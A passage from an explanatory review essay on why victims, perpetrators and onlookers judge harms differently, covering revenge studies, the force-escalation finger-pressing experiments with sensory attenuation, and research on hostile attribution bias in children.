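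The two sides also want different things after a harm. *Reactions to Admissions of Wrongdoing* describes work by Leunissen and colleagues, who found that apologies ease guilt in perpetrators and anger in victims. Perpetrators tend to apologise for unintentional harms, while victims want apologies for intentional ones. A perpetrator who calls a harm an accident can therefore apologise fairly comfortably, but the victim may want him to admit that he meant it. These needs could widen the disagreement about intent, though they could equally result from it.

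### How a harm comes across to other people

People may also slant the story when they tell it, as Stillwell and Baumeister's participants did with a story they had only read. To measure this slant in accounts of real harms, researchers can ask people to rate what happened to them and describe it in writing, then have strangers rate the description.

*What you say and what I hear* (Sikström, Dahl and colleagues, 2021) examined how readers judge the seriousness of violence between partners from victims' accounts. The researchers used 136 accounts from 71 American victims, half about physical violence and half about psychological violence. Another 340 people each rated ten of the accounts. The researchers separated two kinds of miscommunication. Readers can rate the accounts as more or less serious on average than the writers did, or they can fail to tell which incidents the writers thought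 were worst, even if the averages agree. Readers rated physical violence as more serious than its victims had, while psychological violence was harder to convey.

In *How bad is bad?*, Sikström and Dahl (2023) extended the method to offenders and bystanders and added sexual violence. Readers generally rated the violence as worse than the writers had, but mainly when the writer was a victim or a bystander. The ratings differed little or not at all when the writer was an offender.

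Victims' accounts shocked readers, probably because violence seems worse to a stranger than to someone who was there. Victims may instead have made the violence sound worse than they privately thought it was, but bystanders' accounts had the same effect, and bystanders have less reason to exaggerate. If violence does seem worse to strangers, offenders' accounts should have shocked readers too. They didn't, which suggests that offenders softened what they wrote. They may not have meant to mislead, because an offender who sees the violence as mild may describe it mildly.

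However, readers' judgments can also be biased. In the earlier study, Sikström and colleagues changed the sexes of the people in the accounts and showed the altered versions to another 340 readers. These readers were considerably more likely to see violence against a man as severe when they thought the victim was a woman.

### Telling a biased victim from a biased perpetrator

Suppose Ned rates the kick in the car as a 6 out of 10 and Tom rates it as a 3. Ned may be exaggerating, Tom may be playing it down, or both may be wrong. Their ratings alone can't show which is true, and averaging them just assumes that the two are equally biased. Finding out requires a measure of the harm that doesn't depend on either boy, such as a reading from a force sensor on Ned's shin.

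Very few studies have an independent record of a real harm along with accounts from both the person who caused it and the person who suffered it. Carlson's team had a record of every payment, but they tested only the people who gave the money. Stillwell and Baumeister had the original story, but nobody had suffered the harm in it. The German survey had no independent record of what happened, and the studies of partner violence relied on readers' opinions alone. Force-matching experiments measure both the push a person receives and the push they give back, so researchers can detect sensory attenuation, the weaker perception of a force that one's own movement produces.

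A sensor could measure the force of a kick but not how much it hurts, and the same kick hurts more on a shin that is already bruised. Intent is even harder to measure, because only the perpetrator knows it directly, and he may lie or deceive himself. An experimenter can get around this by causing the accident herself. For example, she could secretly make one player's button deliver a louder noise than he chose, so she would know that he didn't intend the extra loudness, whatever the victim believed.

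The best-supported explanation of why victims report greater harm is that victims and perpetrators choose different incidents to describe, since the difference in harm often disappears when both judge the same facts. This explains much less of the gap in intent. Memory has the next most support, because Helion's and Messina's teams used different methods and both found that people recall more wrongs they suffered than wrongs they did. One strong set of experiments supports self-protection, but those experiments involved money rather than injury, and Helion's and McCarthy's results do not support this explanation. Victims and perpetrators clearly attend to different things, but the idea that this changes how much harm they see is mostly conjecture. The evidence is weakest for the idea that they tell the story differently, because it comes from readers whose own judgments shift with the sex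 of the victim.

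## How avengers, their targets and outsiders judge revenge

An avenger is the victim of the first act and the perpetrator of the second, and for the target the roles are reversed. If victims judge a harm more severely than perpetrators do, the two should disagree about both the offence and the revenge. In-Mind's *When does revenge taste sweet?* notes that revenge should in principle be proportionate, "if only from the avenger's point of view".

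Suppose Anna gives a presentation at work and leaves Ben's name off the slides. She finished them at midnight and forgot. Ben did half the analysis and thinks she took credit for it. Two weeks later, their manager asks him whether Anna should lead the next project, and he says she tends to miss deadlines. Someone else gets the project.

In Ben's view, Anna stole months of his work and he made one true remark. If he rated how bad each act was out of ten, he would give the slides a 7 and the remark a 3. Anna would give the slides a 2 and the remark an 8, since she would have corrected the slides if he had mentioned them. A colleague who knew the whole story might give both acts a 5. Ben therefore thinks he let Anna off lightly, Anna thinks he wrecked her chances over a slip, and the colleague thinks they are even.

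Anna and Ben would have quarrelled even if they had disagreed only about the slides, because a remark they both rated a 5 would still have seemed too much to Anna. Their disagreement about the remark makes it look worse to her and also keeps Ben from noticing that he has given her a grievance.

### Two views of a settled score

In a 2008 study by Stillwell, Baumeister and Del Priore, 83 students wrote about a time they had taken revenge and a time someone had taken revenge on them. According to Peters's summary, avengers tended to think their revenge had restored fairness, while targets thought it had gone too far. People in both roles tended to see themselves as the victim.

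The same people therefore defended their own revenge and objected to someone else's. As with other remembered incidents, though, they chose which acts to describe, so the revenge they described suffering may really have been harsher than the revenge they described taking.

In *Your act is worse than mine*, Elshout, Nelissen and van Beest (2017) had avengers and targets rate both the offence and the revenge, and independent raters then judged the same acts. If targets simply recall harsher revenge than avengers do, the raters should see the difference too, and any remaining disagreement comes from how the parties see the acts. The study, which had 148 participants according to Peters, found that avengers and targets chose different events, in ways that suited them. But each side also saw the other's act as worse than its own, and the choice of events did not fully explain this. The raters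 judged the acts to be equal in severity, according to Peters.

### Whether revenge is really excessive

Writers on revenge often describe it as excessive, but a target would probably say so even if the revenge matched the offence exactly. Avengers are no better placed to judge, so the claim needs support from the outside raters.

The most detailed figures come from *Real-life revenge may not effectively deter norm violations* (Elshout, Nelissen and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 1,767 members of a panel that represents the Dutch population. About two-thirds had felt vengeful at some time, and 440 said they had acted on it. The researchers obtained usable accounts from 139 avengers. On a seven-point scale of severity, these avengers rated the offence 5.86 on average and their own revenge 2.80. Three independent raters gave the offences 3.26 and the revenge 3.32, a difference well within the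 margin of error.

The avengers thought they had done much less to the other person than that person had done to them, while the raters thought the two sides had done about the same. This does not fit the simplest account of how revenge escalates, in which avengers overestimate the offence and then try to match it. If that were happening, the avengers would rate the two acts about equally and the raters would find the revenge worse. The avengers may have held back at the time, or they may have played down their revenge afterwards. The two groups disagreed mostly about the offence, which the avengers rated 2.6 points higher than the raters did, and their ratings of the revenge differed by only half a point.

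The raters' verdict is open to question, partly because they knew only what the avengers had written. An avenger who exaggerated the offence or played down the revenge would have made the revenge look more proportionate than it was. People who read several hundred stories may also grade each one against the others, which would pull both averages toward the middle of the scale. Even with equal averages, many avengers could have done far more harm than they suffered, or far less.

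Outsiders who judge identical wrongs often disagree about whether revenge is justified, although Elshout's raters were fairly consistent about severity. *Moral Foundations and Support for Revenge* (2026) tries to trace this disagreement to differences in moral values.

Equal severity is also hard to define because the two acts are usually of different kinds. Elshout and colleagues sorted the acts into 12 categories, such as gossip, violence and damage to property. Of the 90 avengers who reported one offence and one act of revenge, only 25 took revenge with an act from the same category as the offence. Nobody answered infidelity with infidelity or a lie with a lie. The most common form of revenge was to ignore or reject the offender, and 23 acts consisted of reporting the offender to a boss, a judge or another authority. Violence made up 6.9% of the offences and 12.8% of the acts of revenge,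 so at least some avengers seem to have moved to a more dangerous kind of harm, even though average severity was about the same.

*Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take* (Keysar, Converse and colleagues, 2008) reports five experiments using games in which one player either gave the other money or took it. People repaid giving roughly equally but responded more selfishly to taking, even when giving and taking had left both players with the same amounts. Only taking tended to escalate. Misjudging the size of the loss can't explain this, since the players could count the money. They were apparently reacting to what they inferred about the other player from the taking, and a victim can escalate this way without any magnitude gap in the narrow sense.

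### Revenge that looks like a first attack

Anna may never connect Ben's remark with her slides, because she left his name off them by accident, he never complained, and two weeks had passed. As far as she knows, a colleague she got on with has suddenly turned the manager against her.

In *I Avenge; Others Aggress* (Ent and Parton, 2020), people wrote about times they had hurt someone and times someone had hurt them. They were less likely to see revenge as the motive when they were the one who got hurt. Peters gives the difference as *d* = 0.45 in the first study, with 66 people, and *d* = 0.36 in the second, where 146 people each wrote six accounts. Both differences are modest, about as large as the gap in severity that Gosse found for recalled incidents.

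The stories covered hurts of any kind, and the victims' stories again described different incidents from the perpetrators'. Some victims may have done nothing to provoke the hurt. Others may have provoked it without realising, as Anna did, or may have chosen not to mention their own part. Perpetrators also have a reason to slant their stories, because getting even sounds better than hurting someone on a whim.

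Avengers often wait before acting, which probably adds to the confusion. In the Dutch study, only 14% struck back within a minute, and nearly half waited a week or more. The severity of the offence also gives the target little warning. *Situational Precursors of Revenge*, by Elshout, Nelissen and colleagues, found that the same avengers reported offences no more severe than those described by people who had felt vengeful but done nothing. Part of the difference was that the avengers had an opportunity to take revenge.

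Even people who know they were the target of revenge often did not expect it. In a pretest, the same researchers asked 152 people who remembered being a target how they had felt at first. On a seven-point scale, they rated their surprise at 5.23 and their anger at 5.66, which did not differ reliably, and their fear and sadness at around 4. One of them commented that revenge surprises even people who know they did something to deserve it.

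A target who doesn't recognise an act as revenge will judge it without taking the original offence into account. If Anna now tells the manager about a mistake of Ben's, she will think she is responding to an unprovoked attack, while Ben, who considered the matter closed, will think she has started a new dispute.

### What onlookers forgive

Onlookers judge a rude person less harshly when the other person was rude first. Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *Study finds retaliatory incivility is judged less harshly than instigatory incivility*, describes five experiments by Merrick Osborne and colleagues with 848 people in the United States. In one, Reddit users read an invented exchange between two regular contributors to a forum the users cared about, and were about seven times as likely to upvote a rude comment when it answered another rude comment. Hockey and baseball fans were also more lenient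 toward a player who retaliated than toward one who started the confrontation.

The leniency applied only to rudeness toward the person who had started it. In a study about workplaces, participants thought no better of a coworker who was rude to an uninvolved colleague after being provoked than of one who was rude without provocation.

In the last experiment, 240 people read an email exchange in which one employee criticised a colleague's report and another replied. Participants rated rude retaliators as immoral and undeserving of respect, though less so than the person who had been rude first. They thought best of people who replied politely. *Feeling Bad About Feeling Good?*, which reports four experiments with 2,039 people, likewise found that observers judged victims who took revenge as less moral than victims who did not, especially if the avengers enjoyed it.

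The people in Osborne's experiments knew who had started the conflict, because the researchers told them or because they were describing an incident from their own workplace. When two people quarrel, each person's friends usually know only what that person has told them. Ben's friends will hear that it started with the slides, while Anna's will hear that it started with his remark to the manager. Both groups can then apply the same rule about who started it and excuse different people.

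### What makes an avenger stop

If revenge satisfied the avenger, at least one side would have no reason to continue the conflict. McCullough (2015), in *What Does Revenge Want?*, quotes the Apache warrior Geronimo on the slaughter of the Mexican troops who had massacred his mother, wife and children a year earlier. Geronimo said he could not bring back the dead, "but I could rejoice in this revenge".

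Studies disagree about whether people feel better after taking revenge. In a second study by Stillwell and colleagues, 60 people described a time they took revenge and a time they held back. Peters reports that they remained angrier about the time they held back. Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert found nearly the reverse in *The paradoxical consequences of revenge* (2008). People expected to feel better after punishing an offender, but those who did so kept thinking about the person, while those who did not punish moved on. The results may differ because Stillwell's participants chose their own incidents, and people asked about revenge they didn't take easily recall a wrong that still rankles. Carlsmith's team studied people let down by another player in a game, a much smaller injury than many that people remember for years.

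How satisfied avengers feel also depends on how the target responds. The psychologist Mario Gollwitzer and his colleagues ran several experiments in which people punished someone who had treated them unfairly and then received a written message from that person. Victims were most satisfied when the message showed that the offender understood the punishment as a response to the unfair treatment. These findings suggest that avengers want to get a message across as well as cause harm.

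The magnitude gap makes such a reply unlikely. Anna can't tell Ben that she understands why he did it if she doesn't know his remark was about the slides. If she finds out, she may still think that he punished a 2 with an 8, and telling him so would hardly satisfy him.

Gollwitzer's participants read a message but never saw the offender suffer. *What stops revenge taking?* (Eder, Mitschke and Gollwitzer, 2020) tested the effect of visible suffering with a reaction-time game in which the winner of each round sent the loser a blast of noise. Participants lost three rounds to an opponent who chose loud blasts, then won two. After the first win, they watched what they believed was live video of the opponent hearing their noise. The opponents were fictitious, and the recordings showed a man looking pained, angry, sad or calm.

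In the first experiment, the 44 participants turned down the next blast by about half a step more on a five-step scale after seeing the opponent in pain than after seeing a calm face. Anger and sadness made no reliable difference. Across all four experiments, with 191 participants in total, an opponent's anger did not provoke harsher punishment, even when he was clearly angry at the participant. Participants also did not soften the punishment when they were only told that the opponent was suffering.

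Eder and colleagues compare an avenger to a control system that monitors the target for signs of harm and continues until the harm reaches the intended level. A target who hides the pain to deny the avenger satisfaction may therefore get a harsher second blow than one who winces. The stakes in the game were low, since the noise never exceeded 75 decibels, about as loud as a vacuum cleaner. The results apply only to people who had already retaliated, because the analysis left out everyone else.

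In much real revenge, the avenger gets no such signal. People who spread gossip or complain to a boss are often not there when the damage is done. Ben never sees Anna's face when she learns she has lost the project, so nothing corrects his view that the remark was a 3.

These experiments also follow only the avenger, but the exchange continues if the target hits back. The target's response probably depends on the motive they see behind the punishment. People punish to repair a relationship, to regain their standing or simply to hurt, and the target has to guess which. Anna might apologise to a colleague if she thinks he wanted his work acknowledged, but she is unlikely to if she thinks he was after her job.

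## Why people told to return equal force return more

A person who means to hit back as hard as he was hit may still hit harder. *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) tested this with pairs of people who took turns pressing on each other's fingers.

### The finger-pressing game

Six pairs took part. Each player rested the left index finger in a moulded support, beneath a force sensor attached to a lever that a motor could push down. The motor began each round by pressing one player's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons (N), about the weight of an AA battery. That player then pressed the sensor above the partner's left finger for three seconds with the right index finger, and the partner pressed back in the same way. The researchers told each player to apply the force they had just felt. Neither player knew the other's instructions.

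The experiment was small, but the force rose in all six pairs, even though the players' only task was to keep it level. On average, each press was 38% stronger than the one before, so the force nearly doubled every two turns. After eight turns it had grown by 3.2 N, from the weight of a battery to roughly that of a full can of soft drink.

### Pressing with a finger and pressing with a joystick

The players might still have pressed too hard because they were careless, had forgotten how the last push felt, or disliked being pushed by a stranger. To find out, Shergill and colleagues tested another 12 people, each alone. The motor pressed on a person's left index finger for three seconds with a force between 0.5 and 2.75 N, and the person then tried to reproduce that force on the same finger. In one condition, people pressed on the left finger with the right one, through the sensor. In the other,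 they used the right finger to move a joystick that controlled the motor.

People consistently pressed too hard with the finger but were much more accurate with the joystick. For each method, the researchers fitted a straight line relating the force people felt to the force they returned. Perfect matching would give a line that starts at zero and rises by one newton for every newton felt. The line for direct pressing started 0.53 N higher than the joystick line, and its slope was 49% greater. If the joystick matches had been perfect, a person returning a 2 N push with a finger would have pressed with about 3.5 N.

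Carelessness and poor memory can't easily explain this difference, because in both conditions the same people felt the same pushes on the same finger and had to remember them. Dislike of a partner can't explain it, since there was no partner.

Pressing with a finger takes more effort than moving a joystick, however, and some researchers have suggested that activity in one hand simply dulls feeling in the other. Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability in self-touch*, using data from an earlier experiment. The equipment passed the right finger's force to the left at half, full or double strength, so people could produce the same push with a hard press or a light one. If effort dulled feeling, the hard presses should have produced the largest errors, but the estimated weakening was almost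 the same in all three conditions.

### How a predicted touch comes to feel weaker

Shergill and colleagues attribute the error to the way the brain predicts sensation. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also uses a copy of the command to predict what the movement will feel like, then weakens the sensation it expected. This sensory attenuation may help people notice touches that come from outside, and it is one proposed reason why they can't tickle themselves. Because a person's own push feels weaker than it is, they have to press harder than the last push for the two to feel equal.

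The effect does not occur with a joystick because moving one does not normally press on the other hand, so the brain has no ready prediction of the touch.

Researchers have often described the brain as subtracting the predicted sensation from the real one. Valè and colleagues, who include two members of the 2003 team, compared this account with one in which the brain divides the sensation instead. If the brain subtracted a fixed amount, people would not feel their own lightest touches. If it divides, every touch loses the same fraction of its strength. Division fitted the data better in every group. In one set of data, people had to press 1.61 times as hard with the finger as with a slider to get the same sensation, so their own touch felt 38% weaker (1 − 1/1.61). The 38% in the two-person game was an increase in force, and the corresponding increase here is 61%.

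Several experiments support the idea that the weakening comes from a prediction, not a later judgment. In *Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive*, Bays, Flanagan and Wolpert (2006) arranged for people's fingers to miss each other unexpectedly. The touch people had expected to cause still felt weaker. *Motor imagery involves predicting the sensory consequences of the imagined movement* extends the argument to people who only imagine pressing. Brain recordings in *Motor Prediction Reduces Beta-Band Power and Enhances Cerebellar–Somatosensory Connectivity before Self-Touch to Enable Its Attenuation* (2026) showed changes before the touch arrived, including a stronger connection between the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and the area that processes touch.

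Nearly everyone shows the effect. Kilteni and Ehrsson (2022), in *Predictive attenuation of touch and tactile gating are distinct perceptual phenomena*, cite a study that found it in 315 of 322 people. The size of the effect varies, and studies disagree about whether it grows with age. Valè and colleagues estimated that young adults pressed 1.45 times as hard with the finger as with the device, middle-aged adults 1.71 times and older adults 1.97 times. But *Aging exerts a limited influence on the perception of self-generated and externally generated touch*, a preregistered study in which 108 people compared taps, found no significant increase in the effect among those over 65.

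People with schizophrenia match force more accurately than other people. Valè and colleagues found a figure of 1.37 for people with schizophrenia and 1.71 for a comparison group of similar age, though the groups were small and the difference barely exceeded the margin of error. A weaker prediction would explain this, since people who feel their own touch at nearly full strength have less to make up for.

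How much weaker a self-made force feels also depends on the method. Shergill's and Valè's figures come from people holding a steady press. Kilteni and Ehrsson had 24 people compare brief taps instead, and a self-made tap of 2 N felt about 0.25 N weaker than one from a machine. That is a loss of about an eighth, compared with 38% for steady pressing. A punch is brief, so the smaller figure may be the better guide to a fight, though neither may apply.

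### Whether prediction can also strengthen a touch

In *Action enhances predicted touch*, Thomas, Yon and colleagues (2021) questioned whether prediction is what makes self-produced touch feel weaker. Most experiments compare touch during a movement with touch at rest, and moving changes more than what a person expects to feel. In their first experiment, 30 people moved the right index finger downwards to trigger a tap on the left one. The tap felt weaker than a tap at rest when the right finger landed on a button, as usual, but stronger when the finger moved through the air and touched nothing.

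Their other two experiments kept the movement but changed what people expected. Participants learned that each movement would bring a tap to a particular finger, but the researchers then sent a third of the taps to the other finger. Taps on the expected finger felt slightly stronger than taps on the unexpected one. Thomas and colleagues concluded that prediction can make a touch feel stronger, and proposed that much of the usual weakening comes from a general dulling of sensation during movement.

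Job and Kilteni (2023), in *Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch*, replied with three preregistered experiments of 30 people each. They suspected a problem with the comparison Thomas and colleagues had used, in which people got a signal not to move just before they felt the tap. They added a condition in which people relaxed. Taps that people triggered by moving a finger through the air felt neither stronger nor weaker than taps felt while relaxed. Taps after a signal not to move did feel weaker, which could have made the triggered taps seem strong by comparison.

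In their third experiment, people expected to hit a sensor, but in a fifth of the trials it moved out of the way. The tap on their other hand still felt weaker than a tap at rest, though the effect was about 35% smaller than when the fingers made contact. One of the paper's reviewers suggested that the surprise of missing the sensor might have distracted people from the tap. The same objection applies to the experiment by Bays and colleagues, but not to experiments in which people only imagine a movement.

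Job and Kilteni did not repeat the experiments in which taps landed on the wrong finger, so their reply doesn't rule out that expecting a touch can sometimes strengthen it. In the case of the finger-pressing game, the two teams disagree more about what causes the error than about whether it exists. Both teams found that a touch feels weaker when people seem to be pressing one hand against the other.

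### When another team played the game

Researchers have repeated the solo test many times but have studied the two-person game much less. Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016), in *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, ran a version with stronger pushes and found that force did not keep growing.

In the solo test, a person presses the right finger against the left and feels the press in both. In the game, the press lands on somebody else's finger, so the player can judge it only by the feeling in the right finger, which does the pressing. Shergill's team measured the weakening in the left finger, which nobody touches during the player's own turn. People may also feel their own press less strongly in the right finger, but the solo test did not measure that.

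Takagi and colleagues had eight people feel a force and return it with the same finger. They returned too much when the force was below 2 N and too little when it was above. Two people who both do this should drift towards a middle level, whether they start above or below it. The researchers then tested 16 pairs, who sat side by side with a curtain between them and started from pushes of 2 to 10 N. As predicted, the force settled at around 2 to 3 N within six exchanges, so the strongest pushes got weaker.

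Shergill's pairs started far below that level and finished near it. Their game may have ended just as the force was about to level off, in which case the 38% rate applies only to the climb from a very light touch. The two experiments differed in other ways, though. Players in the later one rested for five seconds before pressing back and used the same finger to feel and to press, and none of their exchanges began as low as 0.25 N. A game that starts with a faint push and continues for 20 or 30 turns would help show whether the force levels off.

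Memory could produce some of this levelling. Valè and colleagues found that people remember a force as closer to the average of recent forces than it was, so they return too much after a weak push and too little after a strong one. But Takagi's team tested individuals with forces averaging about 5 N, and people were most accurate at about 2 N, so memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Another 15 pairs played face to face, without the curtain. In 11 of these pairs, both players returned much less force than they had received, and the force quickly faded. In the other four, neither player did this. Takagi and colleagues don't know why so many players held back. The players were strangers, and may have felt uneasy under each other's gaze or sitting so close. They could also see how their partner reacted. Sensory attenuation alone can't account for what players did both with and without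 the curtain, because both groups had the same kind of nervous system.

This makes it harder to use the game to explain fights, since most people who hit each other are face to face. They are also usually angry, unlike the strangers Takagi studied.

### From fingers to quarrels and wars

The finger experiment was immediately used to explain real conflicts. In its press release, *Playground fights 'are wired in the brain' say UCL scientists* (2003), University College London said that two squabbling children who each say the other hit harder may both be telling the truth as they perceive it. It also said that smacking could be more harmful than people had thought. HealthDay's *Too Much Force May Be With You* (2003) described the same cycle among children, "not to mention countries". Three years later, Gilbert used the experiment to help explain the conflicts in Ireland and the Middle East,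 and Rule's *He Hit Me First* (2006) applied Gilbert's argument to disputes in general.

Gilbert also made the experiment sound more like a fight than it was. He wrote that the pain people receive seems more painful than the pain they produce, but Shergill and colleagues measured force, not pain, and a few newtons on a fingertip hardly hurt. Gilbert wrote that each volunteer was convinced that the other was escalating, which is a reasonable guess, but the paper does not report asking the volunteers what they believed.

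The experiment applies most plausibly to shoves, slaps and punches, where one body strikes another. A parent who smacks a child may well feel the smack as lighter than it is, since the parent feels only the sting in their own palm and has to guess what the child feels. Even here, the evidence is indirect, because a smack lands on someone else's body and Job and Kilteni argue that attenuation depends on expecting to touch one's own.

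Ageing gives another reason to think that sensory attenuation is at most a small part of why fights get worse. If it played a large part, and if Valè's estimates for the different age groups are right, older people should escalate more than the young, yet the young are better known for fighting. This is weak evidence, because strength, temper and opportunity also change with age.

The joystick result suggests that the effect should not occur at all when people do harm through a device. An officer who orders an air strike doesn't feel the explosion, so the brain has no sensation to turn down, and the same is true of someone who sends a cruel e-mail. Either may badly underestimate the harm, but it would have to be for another reason, such as ignorance of the damage or a wish to think well of oneself. Rule hoped that technology could help people avoid disproportionate force. It did help in the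 solo test, where people were more accurate with a machine between their two hands, but a joystick would not restrain a person who wanted to hit harder.

The boundary between direct contact and a device isn't perfectly clear. A reviewer of Job and Kilteni's paper pointed out that tapping a sensor to make a motor press on the other hand is already somewhat artificial. The brain may also learn to predict the effects of a familiar tool. Attenuation may also occur with sound. *Behavioural and electrophysiological correlates of sensory attenuation in the somatosensory and auditory modality within a virtual reality setup* (2025) reports that self-made sounds seemed quieter to people in virtual reality, but self-made touches did not seem weaker. People who shout at each other might therefore each underestimate their own volume, which experiments could test.

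Games in which people send each other blasts of noise give a rough idea of what happens when a device delivers the harm. *Both partners' negative emotion drives aggression during couples' conflict* found that real couples tended to match each other's noise levels, with no sign of the increase over the rounds that the researchers had expected. In *Men's impulsivity underpins gender differences in aggressive behaviour* (2025), the noise rose and fell in cycles. These games show that an exchange through a device can stay roughly level even when people are free to escalate, but they don't test how accurately people match a blast, because nobody told the players to return an equal one.

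The finger-pressing game explains how two people who are both trying to be fair could each come to believe that the other is escalating. Suppose a player feels a push of 1 N and answers with 1.38 N, which feels to her like 1 N. Her partner makes the same error and answers with 1.9 N. She thinks that she returned exactly what she received and that he nearly doubled it. He thinks that he answered 1.38 N with 1.38 N, so when her next push arrives at 2.6 N, he concludes that she nearly doubled it. Neither can discover the mistake by paying closer attention to how hard they seem to be pressing.

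## How ambiguous harm is read as deliberate

Sensory attenuation could make a person shove harder than he meant to, but it can't explain why he wanted to shove anyone. Ned kicked his brother because he mistook a clumsy stretch for an attack. Victims in general see more intent in a harm than perpetrators do, but people with a hostile attribution bias are especially quick to see it. Most of the research on this bias concerns children, and much of it grew out of an experiment with a broken puzzle.

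### The broken puzzle

Dodge's *Social cognition and children's aggressive behavior* (1980) describes an experiment with boys aged 7 to 12, half of whom were chronically aggressive, according to their teachers and classmates. Each boy came into a laboratory alone and competed on a puzzle against an unknown boy next door. During a break, he heard over an intercom what he took to be the other boy entering his room and remarking on how much he had done, and then he heard a crash.

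The rival's voice was a recording, and what it said after the first remark varied at random. Some boys heard him say he would mess the puzzle up to stop them winning. Others heard him try to add a few pieces and then exclaim that he hadn't meant to drop it. The rest heard only the first remark and the crash. In every case the puzzle was ruined and the boy lost the prize. The experimenter then left him alone with his rival's half-finished puzzle and secretly filmed him.

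Dodge (2024) reports the results in *Children's Defensive Mindset*, a review of his life's research. After the hostile remark, 47% of the aggressive boys and 40% of the others retaliated. Nobody retaliated after the friendly one. When the rival gave no sign of his intent, 20% of the aggressive boys retaliated, compared with 7% of the others.

Since the damage was always the same, the experiment is good evidence that beliefs about intent affect whether people retaliate, but weaker evidence of a bias towards seeing hostility in ambiguous harm. Dodge writes that the aggressive boys responded to the ambiguous crash as if it had been hostile, but they retaliated less than half as often as after a clearly hostile one. Their behaviour also doesn't show what they believed, because an aggressive boy could have been as unsure as anyone else but needed less certainty before hitting back.

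Dodge also asked boys to imagine, for example, that a classmate had spilled milk on their lap, and to explain why he might have done it. The aggressive boys gave a hostile explanation 25% of the time and the others 17%, so both groups usually assumed an accident. Boys said they would retaliate in 60% of cases where they thought the classmate had meant it, compared with 26% where they thought he hadn't.

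### From noticing a cue to hitting back

In 1994, Crick and Dodge refined a six-step model of what happens between an event like the spilled milk and the response. The boy with the wet lap first takes in cues, such as the other boy's face and tone of voice. He then interprets them as signs of an accident or an attack. Next he feels something, perhaps anger, and forms a goal, which might be to get even or to keep a friend. Possible responses come to mind, he weighs them and picks one, and then he carries it out. In a single turn of a quarrel, the first two steps are judgment, the next three are choice and the last is delivery.

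Hostile attribution bias occurs at the second step, but what a child notices first can make it more likely. A boy who stares at the milk and misses the other boy's look of horror has less reason to think it was an accident. Dodge describes a 1987 study by Gouze in which boys aged four and five watched puppets fight or share, and pressed a button whenever a red light came on. The more the fighting slowed a boy's response, compared with the sharing, the more often he physically attacked other children in the playground.

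Whether a suspicious child retaliates depends on the later steps, when the child judges the possible responses. Depressed children, like aggressive ones, often see hostile intent in an ambiguous provocation. But in research by Garber, Dodge and others, the depressed children thought hitting back was a bad idea and that they would not be good at it, and they preferred to withdraw. Aggressive children thought hitting back was a good and easy response.

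Fontaine and Dodge proposed that people act on a response only if it seems acceptable enough, and that anger, tiredness and alcohol lower the standard. A child who has found no good response may also settle for one he rejected earlier. If they are right, a long argument could turn violent even though neither child has changed his view of the other's motives.

### How strongly the bias is linked to aggression

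*Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited* (Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues, 2019) combined 111 studies with 29,272 participants. Children who were more aggressive tended to see hostile intent more often, but the link was modest (*d* = 0.33). A 2002 review by Orobio de Castro and colleagues found a nearly identical link (*d* = 0.35), but this agreement adds less support than it seems to because the newer review also covers the older studies.

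The strength of the link varied considerably around the average. It was stronger among aggressive children whom their classmates also rejected (*d* = 0.61) than in other aggressive samples (0.30), and stronger among children referred to clinics (0.48) than among those who were not (0.27). However, the clinical studies were much smaller, and small studies are more likely to be published when their results are striking, so publication bias may explain part of that difference. The link also does not appear in every study. *Attributional and attentional bias in children with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits* found no more hostile attribution in children who had conduct problems alone than in typically developing children.

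By far the largest effect came from studies in which children dealt with a real peer in person (*d* = 1.33). Verhoef and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that children fall back on hostile expectations when they are upset. But this figure comes from only three results in two studies. Almost 98% of all the results came from hypothetical stories, which may not upset children much, so the bias may matter more in a playground than the average effect suggests.

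Hostile attribution bias should be linked more strongly to retaliation than to bullying or robbery, which need no provocation. Dodge and Coie watched boys play together over five days and found that the bias predicted angry reactions weakly (*r* = .20) and unprovoked aggression hardly at all (*r* = .05). Verhoef and colleagues found that the bias was linked about as strongly to retaliatory aggression (*d* = 0.36) as to aggression in general (0.33), so they could not confirm that it is specific to retaliation. They note that most aggressive children retaliate at least sometimes, which would make a difference harder to detect.

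Young children often read ambiguous harm as deliberate without growing up violent. In the Brazilian cohort described in *Social Information Processing and Aggressive Behavior in Early Childhood*, just over two-thirds of four-year-olds saw hostile intent, and those who did were no more aggressive than the others at six or seven. The researchers asked the children whether a character was mean, and that wording may have prompted some of the answers. Dodge and his collaborators averaged interviews from four successive years in an American sample and found that children who kept seeing hostility from age four to seven were more aggressive at eight and nine, even after allowing for temperament and family background. Seeing hostility year after year may therefore be a better guide to later aggression than seeing it once at age four.

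### Children in nine countries

Dodge, Malone and colleagues (2015), in *Hostile Attributional Bias and Aggressive Behavior in Global Context*, followed 1,299 children from 12 groups in nine countries for four years, starting at about age eight. In the third year, the children heard ten stories. In one, they were walking to school in new shoes when another child bumped them from behind into a puddle. They said whether the other child had done it by accident or on purpose, and chose how they would respond.

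The children saw hostile intent in 38.5% of the stories and chose to retaliate in 9.8%. They chose retaliation 19.6% of the time when they thought the act was deliberate and 3.7% when they thought it was an accident. In all 12 groups, children were more likely to choose retaliation when they thought the act was deliberate.

This fivefold difference probably overstates how much a given child changes from story to story, although Dodge and colleagues present it as a difference within the same child. The two percentages average out to exactly the overall rate of 9.8%, so they seem to pool all the children's answers, and suspicious children may also be readier to fight whatever the story. The paper's statistical model, which was designed to separate changes within a child from differences between children, gives an odds ratio of 1.46, compared with about 6 from the raw percentages.

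The differences between children were less consistent. Those who inferred more hostility later rated themselves as more aggressive, even after allowing for their earlier aggression, but their mothers' ratings showed no reliable change. Children who readily admit to suspicious thoughts may also readily admit to fighting, which would explain why the link was reliable only in their own ratings. Earlier aggression also predicted later bias, so the influence may run both ways.

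The groups differed widely. According to Dodge's later review, children in Zarqa, Jordan, saw hostile intent 54% of the time, and children in Jinan, China, 17%. Groups with more of this bias tended to have more aggressive children, and the bias statistically accounted for part of the difference in aggression between groups. The Philippines was an exception, with the second-lowest rate of hostile attribution but relatively high aggression. The full chain, from group to bias to planned retaliation to chronic aggression, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = .058).

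### Why a deliberate harm seems larger

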